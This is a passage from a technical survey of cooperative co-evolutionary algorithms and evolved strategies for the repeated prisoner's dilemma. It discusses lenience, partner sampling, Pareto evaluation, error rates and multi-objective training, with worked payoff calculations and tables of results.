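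A real algorithm behaved similarly. Wiegand used two populations of 100 members each, set the peaks at 150 and 140, and scored each candidate by its average result with all partners. When the higher peak was narrowest, none of 50 runs escaped the lower one. An ordinary algorithm with 200 complete pairs scored significantly better at all eight widths, and narrowing the peak affected it much less.

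A second failure can occur even when the table has only one peak. Without crossover, which mixes the codes of two parents, every start in the model led to the best pair on such a table. When Wiegand added crossover to every mating, only 71.6 per cent of starts did. He suggested that crossover speeds up convergence unevenly, so that one population becomes uniform while the other is still searching. The slower population can then adapt only to the one partner that remains, a problem he called loss of gradient.

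Dividing a problem among populations can also prevent an algorithm from ever finding the best team. One example is a string of ones and zeros that scores higher the fewer ones it contains, except that a string of all ones scores highest. The string is split among at least four populations with one member each, and the algorithm accepts a change only if the team's score doesn't fall. A member that changes its part to all ones lowers the score unless every other part is already all ones. Wiegand proved that, as the string grows, the probability of never finding the optimum approaches 1 exponentially fast. If the problem consists of many short strings of this kind, an ordinary algorithm can solve it in a time that depends on their length, but the divided algorithm still fails if it splits even one of them between populations.

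These comparisons support evolving complete teams. Bull and Liu (2023), in *On Cooperative Coevolution and Global Crossover*, took a related approach for problems with a single score by removing the partnering step. They treat what remains as a generalised form of global crossover, in which a child inherits from many parents instead of two. Their results on test landscapes of adjustable ruggedness suggest that this improves on the most widely used form of cooperative co-evolution.

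### Scoring by the best partners

A designer who wants to keep separate populations can change how the scores from several trials are combined into one. Luke and colleagues prefer the maximum, which makes sense in the climbing game because the −30 payoffs don't affect it as long as at least one partner fits.

Suppose the first agent tries action a with three random partners. The chance that none of them plays a is (2/3)³, or 8/27, so the best result is 11 with probability 19/27. It is −30 only if all three play b, which has probability 1/27, and 0 in the remaining 7/27 of cases. The expected best result is (19 × 11 − 30)/27 = 6.63. The same calculation for the other actions gives the following scores.

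| Agent and action | Average | Best of two partners | Best of three partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, a | −6.33 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| First agent, b | −5.67 | 2.56 | 5.37 |
| First agent, c | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| Second agent, a | −6.33 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Second agent, b | −7.67 | 0.56 | 3.81 |
| Second agent, c | 3.67 | 5.00 | 5.52 |

When each member meets two partners, the first agent does equally well with a and c, and the second still does better with c. When each meets three, both agents do best with a. Meeting three partners instead of one triples the trials per generation, from 200 to 600 for two populations of 100, so a budget of 60,000 trials lasts for 100 generations instead of 300.

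Three partners are enough only while a is still common. If 5 per cent of partners play a and the rest play c, action b reliably earns 6, so the first agent needs 16 random partners for a's expected best result to exceed that. If only 1 per cent play a, the agent needs 79. Extra trials are therefore much more useful early in a run than late.

Panait, Sullivan and Luke built a method on this observation in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (2013), an edited version of a 2005 report. They call an agent lenient if it ignores low scores that may be a partner's fault, and they recommend reducing the lenience as learning proceeds. In their evolutionary version, each candidate met ten partners per generation for the first five generations and two per generation after that, and kept its highest score.

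They compared this schedule with fixed numbers of partners from one to ten, giving every method the same budget of 17,600 trials. The main test function had a wide peak of height 950 and a narrow one of height 1,050. Over 250 runs, the average final score with one partner was 960, close to the lower peak. Five partners gave 1,031, ten gave 1,042, and the schedule gave 1,047, significantly more than any fixed number. The schedule was also significantly better than every fixed number on two other functions, and better than all but one of them on a third, though the differences there were tiny. On a fifth function, whose best point is surrounded by many lower peaks, they found no difference in 1,000 runs per method. The three researchers acknowledged that the schedule was a guess, and they left open how to choose a suitable level of lenience.

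Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, added lenience to the replicator equations and studied when the populations converge to the best solution in two coordination problems. They attribute the advantage of lenience, which judges an action by its maximum payoff over several trials, to better information. Early in a run, an action's average payoff mostly measures how often its partners are a poor match, whereas the maximum is closer to what the action can earn with the right partner.

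Instead of sampling more partners, an algorithm can add an estimate of the ideal partner to the score. Wiegand's formula for this is

score = (1 − *δ*) × (average with current partners) + *δ* × (best possible result),

where *δ* is between 0 and 1. At *δ* = 1 the other population no longer affects the score, and the model always converges to a unique best team. In the climbing game with random partners, a overtakes c for the first agent when *δ* is above 4/7 and for the second when it is above 2/3. Once every partner plays b, though, a scores more than b only if *δ* exceeds 37/41, or about 0.90. A modest bias can steer the populations towards a at the start but can't rescue them later.

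In practice, nobody knows the best possible result in advance, since finding it would solve the problem. Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2003) therefore estimated the ideal partner from the history of the run. *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?* (Sullivan, Panait and colleagues, 2005) attributes better results on three problems, including the climbing game, to this kind of bias. Wiegand cautioned that the weight is hard to set. If an exaggerated estimate counts heavily too early, the search may move into a poor region and never leave it, while a weak or late bias makes little difference. In his model, the result also became more sensitive to *δ* as the best peak narrowed.

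All these methods assume that the designer wants the highest team score. Panait, Sullivan and Luke point out that relative overgeneralisation favours robust solutions, and for some problems robustness matters more. If partners keep making mistakes after training, an agent that plays c avoids the −30.

### Lucky draws

Taking the maximum works in the climbing game because a high score can come only from a good match, but when payoffs are noisy, a high score can also come from luck. In one noisy version, (b, b) yields 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, so (a, a) remains the best pair, and averaging over all partners gives the same expected scores as before.

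Scoring by the maximum wrongly favors b over a. With three random partners, the first agent's expected best result for b rises from 5.37 to 7.51, above a's 6.63. Trying more partners makes the error worse. With ten, the first agent's expected best result is 12.70 for b and 10.81 for a, and the second agent's is 11.74 for b and 10.81 for a. Selection can then lead both populations to settle on a pair whose average payoff is 7.

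Sullivan and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing a lenient evolutionary algorithm and three kinds of reinforcement learner. The evolutionary algorithm tested each action five times per generation. At first it used only the best result, then gradually included more until it averaged all five. The reinforcement learners keep a running estimate of each action's value and mostly choose actions with high estimates. The plain version counts every reward. FMQ adds a bonus based on the highest reward an action has earned and how often the action has earned it. The lenient version at first ignores most rewards below the action's current estimate.

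The table gives the percentage of runs in which two learners of the same kind found (a, a), out of 30 sets of 1,000 runs. In the last column, every payoff is noisy but has the same average as before. For example, (a, b) and (b, a) give a payoff of either 5 or −65.

| Both agents | No noise | Noise in (b, b) only | Noise in every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient evolutionary algorithm | 84 | 30 | 20 |
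| Plain reinforcement learning | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| FMQ | 100 | 100 | 14 |
| Lenient reinforcement learning | 99 | 100 | 93 |

Noise did not affect the plain learners, and they did better than the lenient evolutionary algorithm in both noisy games. FMQ worked when one payoff was noisy but failed when all were. Panait, Sullivan and Luke tuned its parameters and got it to about 40 per cent in that game, still below the plain learners.

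Lenient reinforcement learning succeeded because its lenience declines separately for each action. In Panait, Sullivan and Luke's version, every action has a "temperature", which starts at 500 and falls by half a per cent each time the agent uses the action. At high temperatures, the agent ignores about 99 per cent of the rewards that are lower than its estimate. It ignores about 83 per cent of them after some 1,240 uses of the action, and about 16 per cent after 1,700.

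In an example run of the fully noisy game, both agents first came to value action b at nearly 14. As they kept choosing it, its temperature fell and low payoffs began to affect the estimate, which dropped. The agents then tried other actions, and they were still lenient towards action a because they had chosen it less often. They eventually settled on action a and estimated its value accurately.

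The evolutionary algorithm also reduced its lenience, but for all actions at once and on a fixed timetable. It had only ten members per population and a mutation rate of 0.001. Once action a had disappeared from such a population, it was unlikely to return in time, whereas a reinforcement learner keeps an estimate for every action. This is probably why lenience worked so much better in the reinforcement learner than in the evolutionary algorithm, although Sullivan and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

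Making only one of two learners lenient can work worse than making neither lenient. When only the payoff for (b, b) was noisy, a lenient and a plain reinforcement learner together found the best pair of actions in less than 0.1 per cent of runs, compared with 47 per cent for two plain learners. In an example run, the plain learner counted every early penalty, stopped choosing a and b, and stayed with c. The lenient learner then settled on c too, because it had no better reply.

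### Partners as separate objectives

Averages and maxima both reduce a candidate's results to one number. Bucci and Pollack (2005), in *On identifying global optima in cooperative coevolution*, proposed keeping the results separate. They treated every possible partner as a test and compared candidates by Pareto dominance over all the tests, much as Noble and Watson had done with poker opponents.

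In the climbing game, the first agent's actions a, b and c then score (11, −30, 0), (−30, 7, 6) and (0, 0, 5) with partners a, b and c. Action a is best with partner a, and b is best with partners b and c. Action c is never best, but it beats a with partners b and c, and it beats b with partner a. No action dominates another, so all three survive. The same is true of the second agent's actions.

The argument extends to any game with a unique highest payoff. When paired with the right partner, the action that earns this payoff scores higher than every alternative, so nothing can dominate it. One copy of that partner in the other population is enough, whereas an average score depends on how common the partner is. Bucci and Pollack describe the benefit as a finer-grained comparison, which can show that two candidates have different abilities even when one has the higher overall score.

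Noise does less damage here than it does to a maximum. In the fully noisy game, a earns at least 10 with partner a, while b and c never earn more than 8 with that partner, so a stays non-dominated whatever payoffs are drawn. The designer still has to choose a team from the remaining pairs, and a single trial of (b, b) may return 14. Choosing correctly requires averaging repeated trials of each pair separately.

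Keeping every partner as an objective requires many trials. Two populations of 100 have 10,000 possible pairs, so a full comparison takes 10,000 trials per generation, 50 times as many as testing each member once. Adding a third role, with its own population of 100, raises the number of trials to a million.

Dominance also becomes less useful for selection as the number of partners grows. If two candidates' scores are independent and random, the chance that either dominates the other is 1/2^(*m*−1) with *m* partners, or one in four with three partners and one in 512 with ten. Most candidates then survive, so selection has little effect.

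Testing against a sample of partners requires fewer evaluations but loses the guarantee. If the sample for the first agent leaves out partner a, the remaining scores are (−30, 0) for a, (7, 6) for b and (0, 5) for c. Action b now dominates both others, so the algorithm discards a.

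## Experiments that co-evolve strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Evolutionary algorithms can search sets of strategies far too large for exact analysis, and since the 1980s researchers have used them to see what evolves when strategies play one another. Cooperation often evolves from random initial strategies. The experiments differ in how long it lasts, how many mistakes it can withstand and whether the winning strategies ever defect first. Much of this variation is due to differences in the experiments' settings.

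### Axelrod's genetic algorithm

TFT won both computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) then tested whether a genetic algorithm starting from random strategies could find any as good as TFT.

Each strategy determined its next move from the outcomes of the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories, and a strategy needs one letter, C or D, for each. Six more letters encode the two players' assumed moves in three rounds before the game, so the strategy has a history to use at the start. Strings of 70 letters allow 2⁷⁰ strategies, about 10²¹.

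In the main experiment, strategies evolved against eight fixed opponents. Axelrod took these from the entries in his second tournament and weighted them so that a strategy's results against them closely predicted its result against the whole field. Twenty strategies played each opponent for 151 rounds, and a run lasted 50 generations. An average strategy got one mating, and a strategy one standard deviation above the average got two. Each new string underwent one crossover and half a mutation on average.

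Over 40 runs, the median evolved strategy typically scored about as well as TFT, whose weighted average was 428 points per game (constant mutual cooperation yields 453). Most of the evolved strategies made the same choice as TFT would 95 per cent of the time. In 11 runs, however, the median reached 450. These populations had evolved strategies that defected in the first round and sometimes in the second. The strategies used each opponent's response to identify the one they could exploit, and returned to cooperating with most of the others, which no tournament entry had managed to do.

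Axelrod did not consider these strategies better than TFT in general, because they suited eight opponents in fixed proportions. In a population that could change, the exploited opponent would become rare. He also noted that most runs never found these strategies. Once a population plays like TFT, a mutant that opens with a defection loses points unless it can already use what the defection reveals about its opponent. When Axelrod removed crossover, only 5 of 40 runs reached 450. He concluded that sexual reproduction helps the search, though the difference between 11 runs with crossover and 5 without barely passes the one-tailed test he used.

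In a second experiment, the 20 strategies played one another instead of the eight fixed opponents. Axelrod made ten such runs and tracked the average score, which typically fell for the first ten or twenty generations and then climbed as cooperation spread. Few random strategies respond to what their partner does, and defection always scores best against an unresponsive partner. A few reciprocating players are then enough for reciprocity to start spreading. Two TFT players among 18 defectors average about 166 points over 151 rounds, while the defectors average 151. The runs lasted 50 generations, which was long enough to show cooperation emerging but too short to show much about whether it lasts.

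### Automata that make mistakes

Miller (1989) represented strategies as finite automata, which, unlike a table of three-round histories, can represent a strategy that counts defections or never forgives one. An automaton has several states, each with a move to play and a rule for which state comes next after each possible move by the partner. TFT needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The automata played one another with either perfect or imperfect reports of their partners' moves. The later version, *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, attributes significant differences among the evolved strategies to the accuracy of these reports.

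Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, measured how frequent errors can become before cooperation breaks down. Thirty automata with up to eight states played each other and their own copies for 200 rounds. Each generation kept the 20 best and added ten mutated copies of good performers. Each run lasted 500 generations. Ioannou did 30 runs at each error level and recorded the average payoffs and the automaton that prevailed. He distinguished implementation errors, in which a player makes the wrong move, from perception errors, in which it misreads the partner's move.

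| Type of error | Error rate at which ALLD prevailed in half the runs |
|---|---|
| Both types at the same rate | 2% |
| Perception errors only | between 3.8% and 3.9% |
| Implementation errors only | 5.3% |

With both types of error at 0 or 1 per cent, the winners varied, but all responded to their partner's moves. As errors increased, automata used fewer states, reciprocated cooperation less and punished defection more reliably. The thresholds are less precise than they look, because with perception errors alone, ALLD won 13 of 30 runs at 3.8 per cent and 18 of 30 at 3.9 per cent, a difference that chance can easily produce.

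Perception errors do more harm than implementation errors because ALLD, which ignores its partner's moves, is immune to them, whereas a reciprocator that mistakes a defection for cooperation will cooperate and be exploited. Implementation errors occasionally make ALLD cooperate. Even at the 2 per cent threshold, errors are frequent, averaging about 16 in a 200-round match.

Errors alone don't account for ALLD's success in Ioannou's simulations. In his own calculation, with both types of error at 2 per cent, TFT averages 2.25 per round against itself and 1.02 against ALLD, while ALLD averages 1.21 against TFT and 1.06 against itself. TFT is ahead as soon as two of the 30 players use it. Ioannou presents the simulation results as evidence that cooperation evolves only because most models leave out mistakes, but this calculation complicates that conclusion.

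Mutation partly explains this result. Ioannou gave each of the 25 elements in a new automaton's code a 4 per cent chance of changing, and found that rates of 8 and 12 per cent strongly favoured ALLD. The encoding probably contributes, because ALLD needs only one state and can depend on as few as four elements, while TFT needs seven elements. At a rate of 4 per cent, a copy of ALLD keeps all its essential elements 85 per cent of the time and a copy of TFT 75 per cent. At 12 per cent, the figures are 60 and 41 per cent. The 2 per cent threshold therefore depends as much on this algorithm as on the game.

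### Memories that can grow

Ioannou fixed the maximum number of states in advance, but Kristian Lindgren's 1991 model, in *Evolutionary Phenomena in Simple Dynamics*, let the length of memory evolve too. The shortest strategies have two letters, the replies to a partner's cooperation and defection, so TFT is CD. One kind of mutation doubles the string to CDCD, which allows replies to depend on the player's own last move as well. At first the two halves are identical, so the new strategy plays like TFT and earns exactly the same. Later mutations can make the halves differ, and changing two letters of CDCD can produce win-stay, lose-shift.

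Lindgren's players made occasional mistakes in an infinitely long game, and he calculated their average payoffs instead of playing the matches out. He tracked the payoffs and each strategy's share of the population over tens of thousands of generations. Long stable periods, in which a few strategies held most of the population, alternated with rapid turnover and sometimes a collapse of cooperation. In the more durable cooperative populations, players remembered the last two moves by each player. They punished a defection briefly and then returned to cooperation, so a single mistake reduced their payoffs only slightly. A new mutant could still end thousands of generations of stability, much as drift ends stability in the cycle of ALLD, TFT and ALLC.

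### Choosing partners

In most of these experiments everyone has to play everyone else. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues (1994), in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players choose partners and refuse offers. Each of 30 players, automata with 16 states, kept an expected payoff for every other player and updated it after each meeting:

new expectation = *ω* × old expectation + (1 − *ω*) × payoff just received.

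In each of 150 iterations, a player offered a game to the partner from whom it expected the highest payoff, and refused anyone from whom it expected less than a minimum. In the standard version, expectations started at 3, the weight *ω* on the old expectation was 0.7, and the minimum was 1.6. A cooperator exploited once lowers its expectation of that partner to 2.1 and keeps playing. A second exploitation lowers it to 1.47, and the cooperator then refuses that partner. When two defectors earn 1 from each other in every game, their expectations fall from 3 to 2.4, 1.98, 1.69 and 1.48, so they stop playing each other after four games.

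Ashlock and colleagues made 40 runs at each setting and measured average payoff. With random partners and no refusal, many populations did not reach full cooperation within 500 generations, though few ended in full defection. With choice and refusal, nearly all populations settled into either constant cooperation, with an average payoff of 3, or a pattern in which each player defected once against every other player and then cooperated, with an average of 2.69.

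Refusal could also stop players from interacting altogether. Ashlock and colleagues call players who find everyone intolerable, and so neither make nor accept offers, wallowers. In the standard version, a wallower receives 1.6 per iteration for staying alone. When they lowered *ω* to 0.4, players refused a partner after being exploited once, and two defectors parted after two games. Some populations then remained isolated for many generations, and cooperative mutants scored even lower than their defecting relatives. Isolated populations also appeared when the payoff for staying alone was almost as high as for mutual cooperation, or when the payoff for having an offer refused rose from 1 to 2.75. With the higher refusal payoff, defectors could benefit from being refused whenever a cooperator appeared.

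The starting population also mattered. A random 16-state automaton has only a 4.9 per cent chance of cooperating in every round with a copy of itself, so a starting population of 30 contains about 1.5 such cooperators on average, and 22 per cent of starting populations contain none. With low values of *ω*, isolation appeared only when the expected number of these cooperators was small. A population that starts without them can gain them only through mutation or crossover, and all its members may have stopped playing before that happens.

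Ashlock and colleagues also let the minimum or *ω* evolve along with the strategies. Populations typically became intolerant of any player that defected even once against a cooperator. Their average payoffs were higher than with random partners but lower than with the fixed settings, so selection among individuals didn't produce the level of tolerance that was best for the group.

Paul Darwen and Xin Yao changed the moves instead of the matching, by allowing levels of cooperation between full cooperation and defection. Their later paper *Why More Choices Cause Less Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2001) gives the main result in its title. One difficulty may be that players can settle on a middle level, which doesn't exist when there are only two moves. For example, if payoffs vary smoothly between the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who both cooperate at half strength earn 2.25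 each. If each copies the other's last level, they stay there indefinitely because neither sees a higher level to copy.

### Too little mutation and too much

Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020), in *Dynamics of heuristics selection for cooperative behavior*, varied the mutation rate over a much wider range. They placed 1,024 agents on a grid or a random network, each with four neighbours. In each generation, neighbours played 100 rounds with payoffs proportional to 5, 3, 1 and 0, and agents then competed locally to reproduce. They ran each setting 100 times for 500,000 generations and measured the share of cooperative moves.

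The agents didn't store a reply for every history. Each had a general tendency to cooperate and four weights for what it remembered about a neighbour: whether the neighbour had cooperated with it, whether the neighbour had defected against it, how often the neighbour cooperated with others, and how much the neighbour had earned. If *s* is the weighted sum including the general tendency, the agent cooperated with probability

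1/(1 + e^(−0.05*s*)).

A sum of 64 gives 96 per cent and a sum of −64 gives 4 per cent.

Without mutation, cooperation ranged from full to very little, depending on the starting population. When 5 per cent of newborns had one bit of their code flipped, all runs with one round of memory became highly cooperative, and about 90 per cent of agents on the grid were cooperators or conditional cooperators. When every newborn had a flipped bit, cooperation almost disappeared. Longer memories raised cooperation and made it more resistant to mutation. Agents without memory soon defected completely in runs without mutation, so reproduction among neighbours alone could not sustain cooperation.

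A low mutation rate lets a population escape a bad start, but a high rate destroys reciprocators faster than selection can replace them. The rate at which mutation becomes harmful depends on the encoding. Flipping the leading bit of a weight changes the weight by 128, which can turn a probability of 96 per cent into 4 per cent. Changing one letter in Axelrod's strings usually alters the reply to only one history in 64. Axelrod's rate of half a mutation per string falls well inside the range that Cardoso and colleagues covered, but it changed behaviour much less.

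In another version, agents could also measure how similar a neighbour's code was to their own. The level of cooperation hardly changed, but the agents now relied mostly on similarity and much less on direct reciprocity. Most would no longer cooperate with an unrelated stranger in a single round. So two populations with the same share of cooperative moves can treat outsiders very differently.

### Cooperators that have met only cooperators

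Co-evolution tests strategies only in situations that arise within the population. Under Axelrod's encoding, if everyone assumes a cooperative past and cooperates from the first round, only the reply to three rounds of mutual cooperation is ever used. The other 63 replies, including those to a defection, can change without affecting anyone's score. This is the drift from TFT towards ALLC on a larger scale. Machine-learning researchers would call the result overfitting, because the strategies do well against their current partners but fail against others.

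Darwen and Yao (1995), in *On evolving robust strategies for iterated prisoner's dilemma*, also used round-robin tournaments. Their populations had nearly always converged by about 250 generations, and cooperation almost always became dominant. In some populations, a strategy that defected first then appeared and exploited the naive cooperators. The average score dropped suddenly but soon recovered, because less naive cooperators did well against the exploiter and spread.

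To prevent such naivety, Darwen and Yao added a strong, unchanging strategy to the opponents that every member faced. The evolved strategies then played better against that opponent and, more importantly, against others they had never met. Placing expert strategies in the initial population also helped, but only in small numbers, because too many reduced the population's diversity.

Even one fixed opponent can matter in the ten-round game. If ALLD joins 20 cooperating players as an extra opponent that never reproduces, TFT averages 28.95 points per match and ALLC 28.5. This small difference means that TFT is no longer neutral against ALLC, and selection continues to favor the ability to retaliate. The choice of extra opponent still limits what the population learns, because training against ALLD does not select for defenses against a partner that cooperates for fifty rounds before defecting.

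### Training against a large library

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against fixed opponents, as Axelrod had, but used more than 170 of them. These came from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of published and contributed strategies. Despite the title, most of the training was evolutionary. By default, the algorithm ran for 500 generations and kept the best 10 of 40 candidates in each. The candidates were lookup tables, automata, small neural networks and hidden Markov models, which resemble automata but change state and choose moves at random. Harper and colleagues used a different search method to train another group of lookup tables, whose entries were probabilities.

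They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match, and ranked the strategies by points per round. Trained strategies took the first 11 places. The best was a lookup table that used the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves, and it averaged 2.955. The best human-designed strategy averaged 2.857, and TFT never won a tournament. The top strategies did not defect first, but they retaliated quickly.

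The number of matches a strategy won was a poor predictor of its total score. ALLD outscored its opponent in about 162 of 175 matches but did not finish in the top 15 on points. The highest-scoring strategy won only about 48 matches, because two players who cooperate throughout draw 600 to 600.

The contrast with Axelrod's 450-point strategies, which always opened with a defection, probably comes from the opponents. Harper and colleagues' library includes Grudger, which cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. A player who always defects earns 5 + 199 = 204 points against Grudger, instead of the 600 from cooperating throughout. Most of Axelrod's eight opponents would cooperate again after a kind of apology, so a test defection lost far fewer points. Harper and colleagues suggest that harsh retaliators in the training set may explain why extortionate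 strategies didn't evolve.

The tournament mostly tested trained strategies on opponents they had already met in training, so it measures how well they fit the library more than how well they would play against new opponents. Some opponents were new, because most of the training used an earlier version of the library. One of these, the human-designed Desired Belief Strategy, came first when each move had a 5 per cent chance of being reversed, with 2.573 points per round. Two strategies trained with noise came next, with 2.534 and 2.515, and the best of those trained without noise scored 2.410. This ranking differed from the one in the tournament without noise.

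Human-designed strategies have the same problem. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes thousands of simulated tournaments with over 195 strategies. Strategies that excelled under Axelrod's conditions often failed against a wider variety of opponents, and the winners adapted to their surroundings.

### Training for score and training for survival

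A strategy that scores well in a tournament may still die out in an evolving population. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) trained automata for survival instead. They used the Moran process, which repeatedly copies a member chosen with probability proportional to its payoff and replaces a random member with the copy. Without mutation, one type eventually takes over. Each candidate started as half of a small population, with an opponent as the other half, and its fitness was its average chance of taking over across 150 different opponents.

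This training produced three automata, TF1, TF2 and TF3. TF1 and TF2 evolved a handshake, an opening sequence by which a strategy recognises copies of itself. TF1 plays C, C, D and continues to cooperate only if its partner has done the same. TF2 opens with C, D and also cooperates mainly with copies of itself. TF3 has no handshake and cooperates with any strategy that cooperates, though it tolerates only a few defections. Only TF3 was trained with noise, at 1 per cent, but the population size also differed, so the cause of its different behaviour isn't clear.

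Knight and colleagues then paired 164 strategies in every combination, in populations of 2 to 14, with a fixed number of rounds per match. The table gives average chances for populations of 14. The human-designed Collective Strategy cooperates in the first round and defects in the second as a handshake.

| Strategy | Training | Chance that one newcomer takes over | Chance that 13 residents survive one newcomer |
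|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral strategy, for comparison | none | 0.071 | 0.929 |
| Evolved 16-state automaton | tournament score | 0.210 | below 0.958 |
| TF3 | survival | 0.185 | 0.959 |
| TF2 | survival | below 0.185 | 0.995 |
| TF1 | survival | below 0.185 | 0.997 |
| Collective Strategy | none | below 0.185 | 0.998 |

The score-trained automaton was the best invader of all 164 strategies, while the strategies with handshakes were the best at resisting invasion. Two strategies that never defect first earn the same when they meet, so chance decides which takes over, and a single newcomer succeeds with probability 1/14. A handshake makes the payoffs unequal. Over 200 rounds, Collective Strategy earns 598 points against its own copy, losing only 2 to the mutual defection in round two. Against TFT it earns 206 and TFT earns 201. A lone TFT player among 13 Collective Strategy players therefore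 averages 201 points per match to their 568, and almost always dies out. Collective Strategy is also a poor invader for the same reason, since a lone player among TFT players averages 206 to their 569.

Handshakes also block the usual path to collapse, since an ALLC mutant fails the test and can't drift in. But a mutant that gives the right signal and then always cooperates earns the same as the residents, so it can drift in. The library contains such a strategy, called Handshake, and if it became common, a defector that imitated the signal could exploit it. Knight and colleagues used populations with only two types at a time and no mutation, so this sequence could not occur in their experiments. They also expected noise to weaken handshakes, because a single error can make a copy look like a stranger.

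The strategies' rankings depend heavily on population size. In a population of two, a strategy never plays a copy of itself before one strategy has taken over, so outscoring the opponent is an advantage. ALLD, which always defects, ranked second in this setting, and an extortionate strategy ranked sixteenth. As invaders of populations of 14, they ranked 101st and 145th. Knight and colleagues doubted that any single strategy could do much better at both invading and resisting invasion, because a stricter handshake (the opening moves a strategy uses to recognize its copies) requires a defection that loses points against other strategies. Training strategies on both objectives at once would test this directly.

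### Which settings matter

Game length explains little of the disagreement between these experiments. All of the finite games with a stated length lasted between 100 and 200 rounds. At those lengths, TFT needs to make up only 0.25 to 0.5 per cent of a well-mixed population without errors to displace ALLD, so two TFT players are enough in populations of 20 or 30. The number of generations matters much more. Axelrod's co-evolving runs ended after 50 generations, while cooperation was still becoming established, whereas Darwen and Yao's populations took about 250 to converge. If an experiment stops soon after cooperation appears, cooperation will seem more secure than it is.

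Noise affected Ioannou's simulations and Harper and colleagues' tournament differently because only Ioannou's opponents evolved. In the simulations, ALLD prevailed in half the runs at an implementation error rate of 5.3 per cent. In the tournament, with 5 per cent of moves reversed, ALLD wasn't among the 15 highest scorers, and the best strategies still averaged over 2.5 points. The tournament used a fixed library of strategies, so cooperative ones remained available as partners however badly they scored. In a co-evolving population, strategies that suffer from errors disappear, which leaves reciprocators with fewer partners worth cooperating with.

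Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how the studies measured cooperation. Cardoso and colleagues counted cooperative moves, but most of the others reported payoffs, and the same average payoff can come from different levels of cooperation. An average of 2.5 points per round can arise when the partners in every pair take turns exploiting each other, so that half of all moves are cooperative, or when three quarters of the pairs always cooperate and the rest always defect. With partner choice, an average of 1.6 can even occur in a population where nobody plays. The average payoff can therefore rise while cooperation falls, which an experimenter would detect only by also recording the moves.

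## Experiments that give repeated-game strategies two objectives

Most of the experiments so far selected strategies by a single number, usually a strategy's own payoff. Other researchers have given each strategy two objectives and kept the strategies on the Pareto front. Whether any cooperator survives can depend on which second objective is used.

### Helping or hurting the opponent

If ALLC, ALLD and TFT each play a ten-round match against each of the three strategies, including itself, with the payoffs from the earlier ten-round table, their totals over the three matches are as follows.

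| Strategy | Own total | Opponents' total |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 60 | 110 |
| ALLD | 74 | 19 |
| TFT | 69 | 74 |

If the objectives are to maximize a strategy's own score and minimize its opponent's, ALLD dominates the other two strategies and is alone on the Pareto front. If the objectives are to maximize both scores, no strategy dominates another, so all three are on the front.

The totals assume that the three opponents are equally common, which co-evolution doesn't guarantee. Suppose a share *x* of a large population plays TFT and the rest play ALLD. TFT's opponents average 14 + 16*x* and ALLD's opponents average 10 − *x*. TFT's own score exceeds ALLD's once *x* passes the threshold of 1/17, but TFT's opponents always score more than ALLD's. With a low opponent score as the second objective, ALLD dominates TFT below the threshold and neither dominates above it, so TFT can never push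 ALLD off the front. With a high opponent score as the second objective, TFT dominates above the threshold and neither dominates below it, so a lone TFT player among defectors keeps its place without relying on luck.

Having a cooperator on the Pareto front does not ensure that it is chosen. In the three-strategy example, ALLD is also on the front, and a designer who wants both sides to score highly will still pick it if the final choice depends on a strategy's own score. NSGA-II's rule for thinning a crowded front doesn't help either. If there is room for only two strategies, it drops TFT, which lies in the middle, and keeps ALLC and ALLD at the two ends, leaving a defector and a strategy it can exploit.

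### Evolving for a high own score and a low opponent score

*Optimal Strategies of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Problem for Multiple Conflicting Objectives* (Deb and Mittal, 2009) used NSGA-II to search for strategies that maximise their own score and minimise the opponent's. Each strategy was a 70-bit string in Axelrod's encoding. The opponents were 16 fixed strategies that later work calls Axelrod's players. They include ALLC, ALLD, TFT, a random player and Spiteful (the same strategy as Grudger), which never forgives a defection.

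Deb and Mittal then entered their best strategies in a round-robin tournament with all 16. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Finocchiaro and Mathias (2020) report that the evolved strategies consistently outperformed the fixed ones and beat a strategy evolved only for its own score. Strategies evolved to maximise the difference between the two scores did less well than those evolved on the two scores separately.

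In the three-strategy example, the same two objectives left only ALLD on the front, although ALLD would do poorly in many tournaments. The difference lies in the opponents. If Spiteful replaces ALLC as an opponent, ALLD's own total falls from 74 to 38 and its opponents' total rises to 28, while TFT's totals stay at 69 and 74, so neither strategy dominates the other. Against opponents that retaliate, cooperative strategies score high enough to stay on the front, even though one objective is to keep opponents' scores low.

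The same opponent shows why the difference between the scores is a poor objective. Over 150 rounds, ALLD earns 154 points against Spiteful, which earns 149. Two players who cooperate throughout earn 450 each. The difference is 5 in the first match and 0 in the second, so an algorithm that maximises the difference ranks 154 points above 450, whereas one that uses dominance keeps both strategies.

It is less obvious why two objectives should work better than own score alone, since the tournament ranks players by own score. The second objective probably helps by preserving variety. In most of Axelrod's runs, strategies that tested their opponents with a defection never became established. On Deb and Mittal's front, such a strategy can survive if its defections lower the opponents' scores, and later mutations may make the test profitable. However, the tournament used the same opponents as training,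 so the victory is weak evidence of how well the strategies would play against new ones.

Deb and Mittal also searched the non-dominated strategies for sub-strategies, which are recurring patterns of replies, to work out which properties a winning strategy needs. A reply that appears all along the front is useful, or at least not harmful, whichever trade-off a player makes. Some replies may be shared only because strategies with a common ancestor inherited the same reply to a history that never occurs.

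### Objectives that reward mutual cooperation

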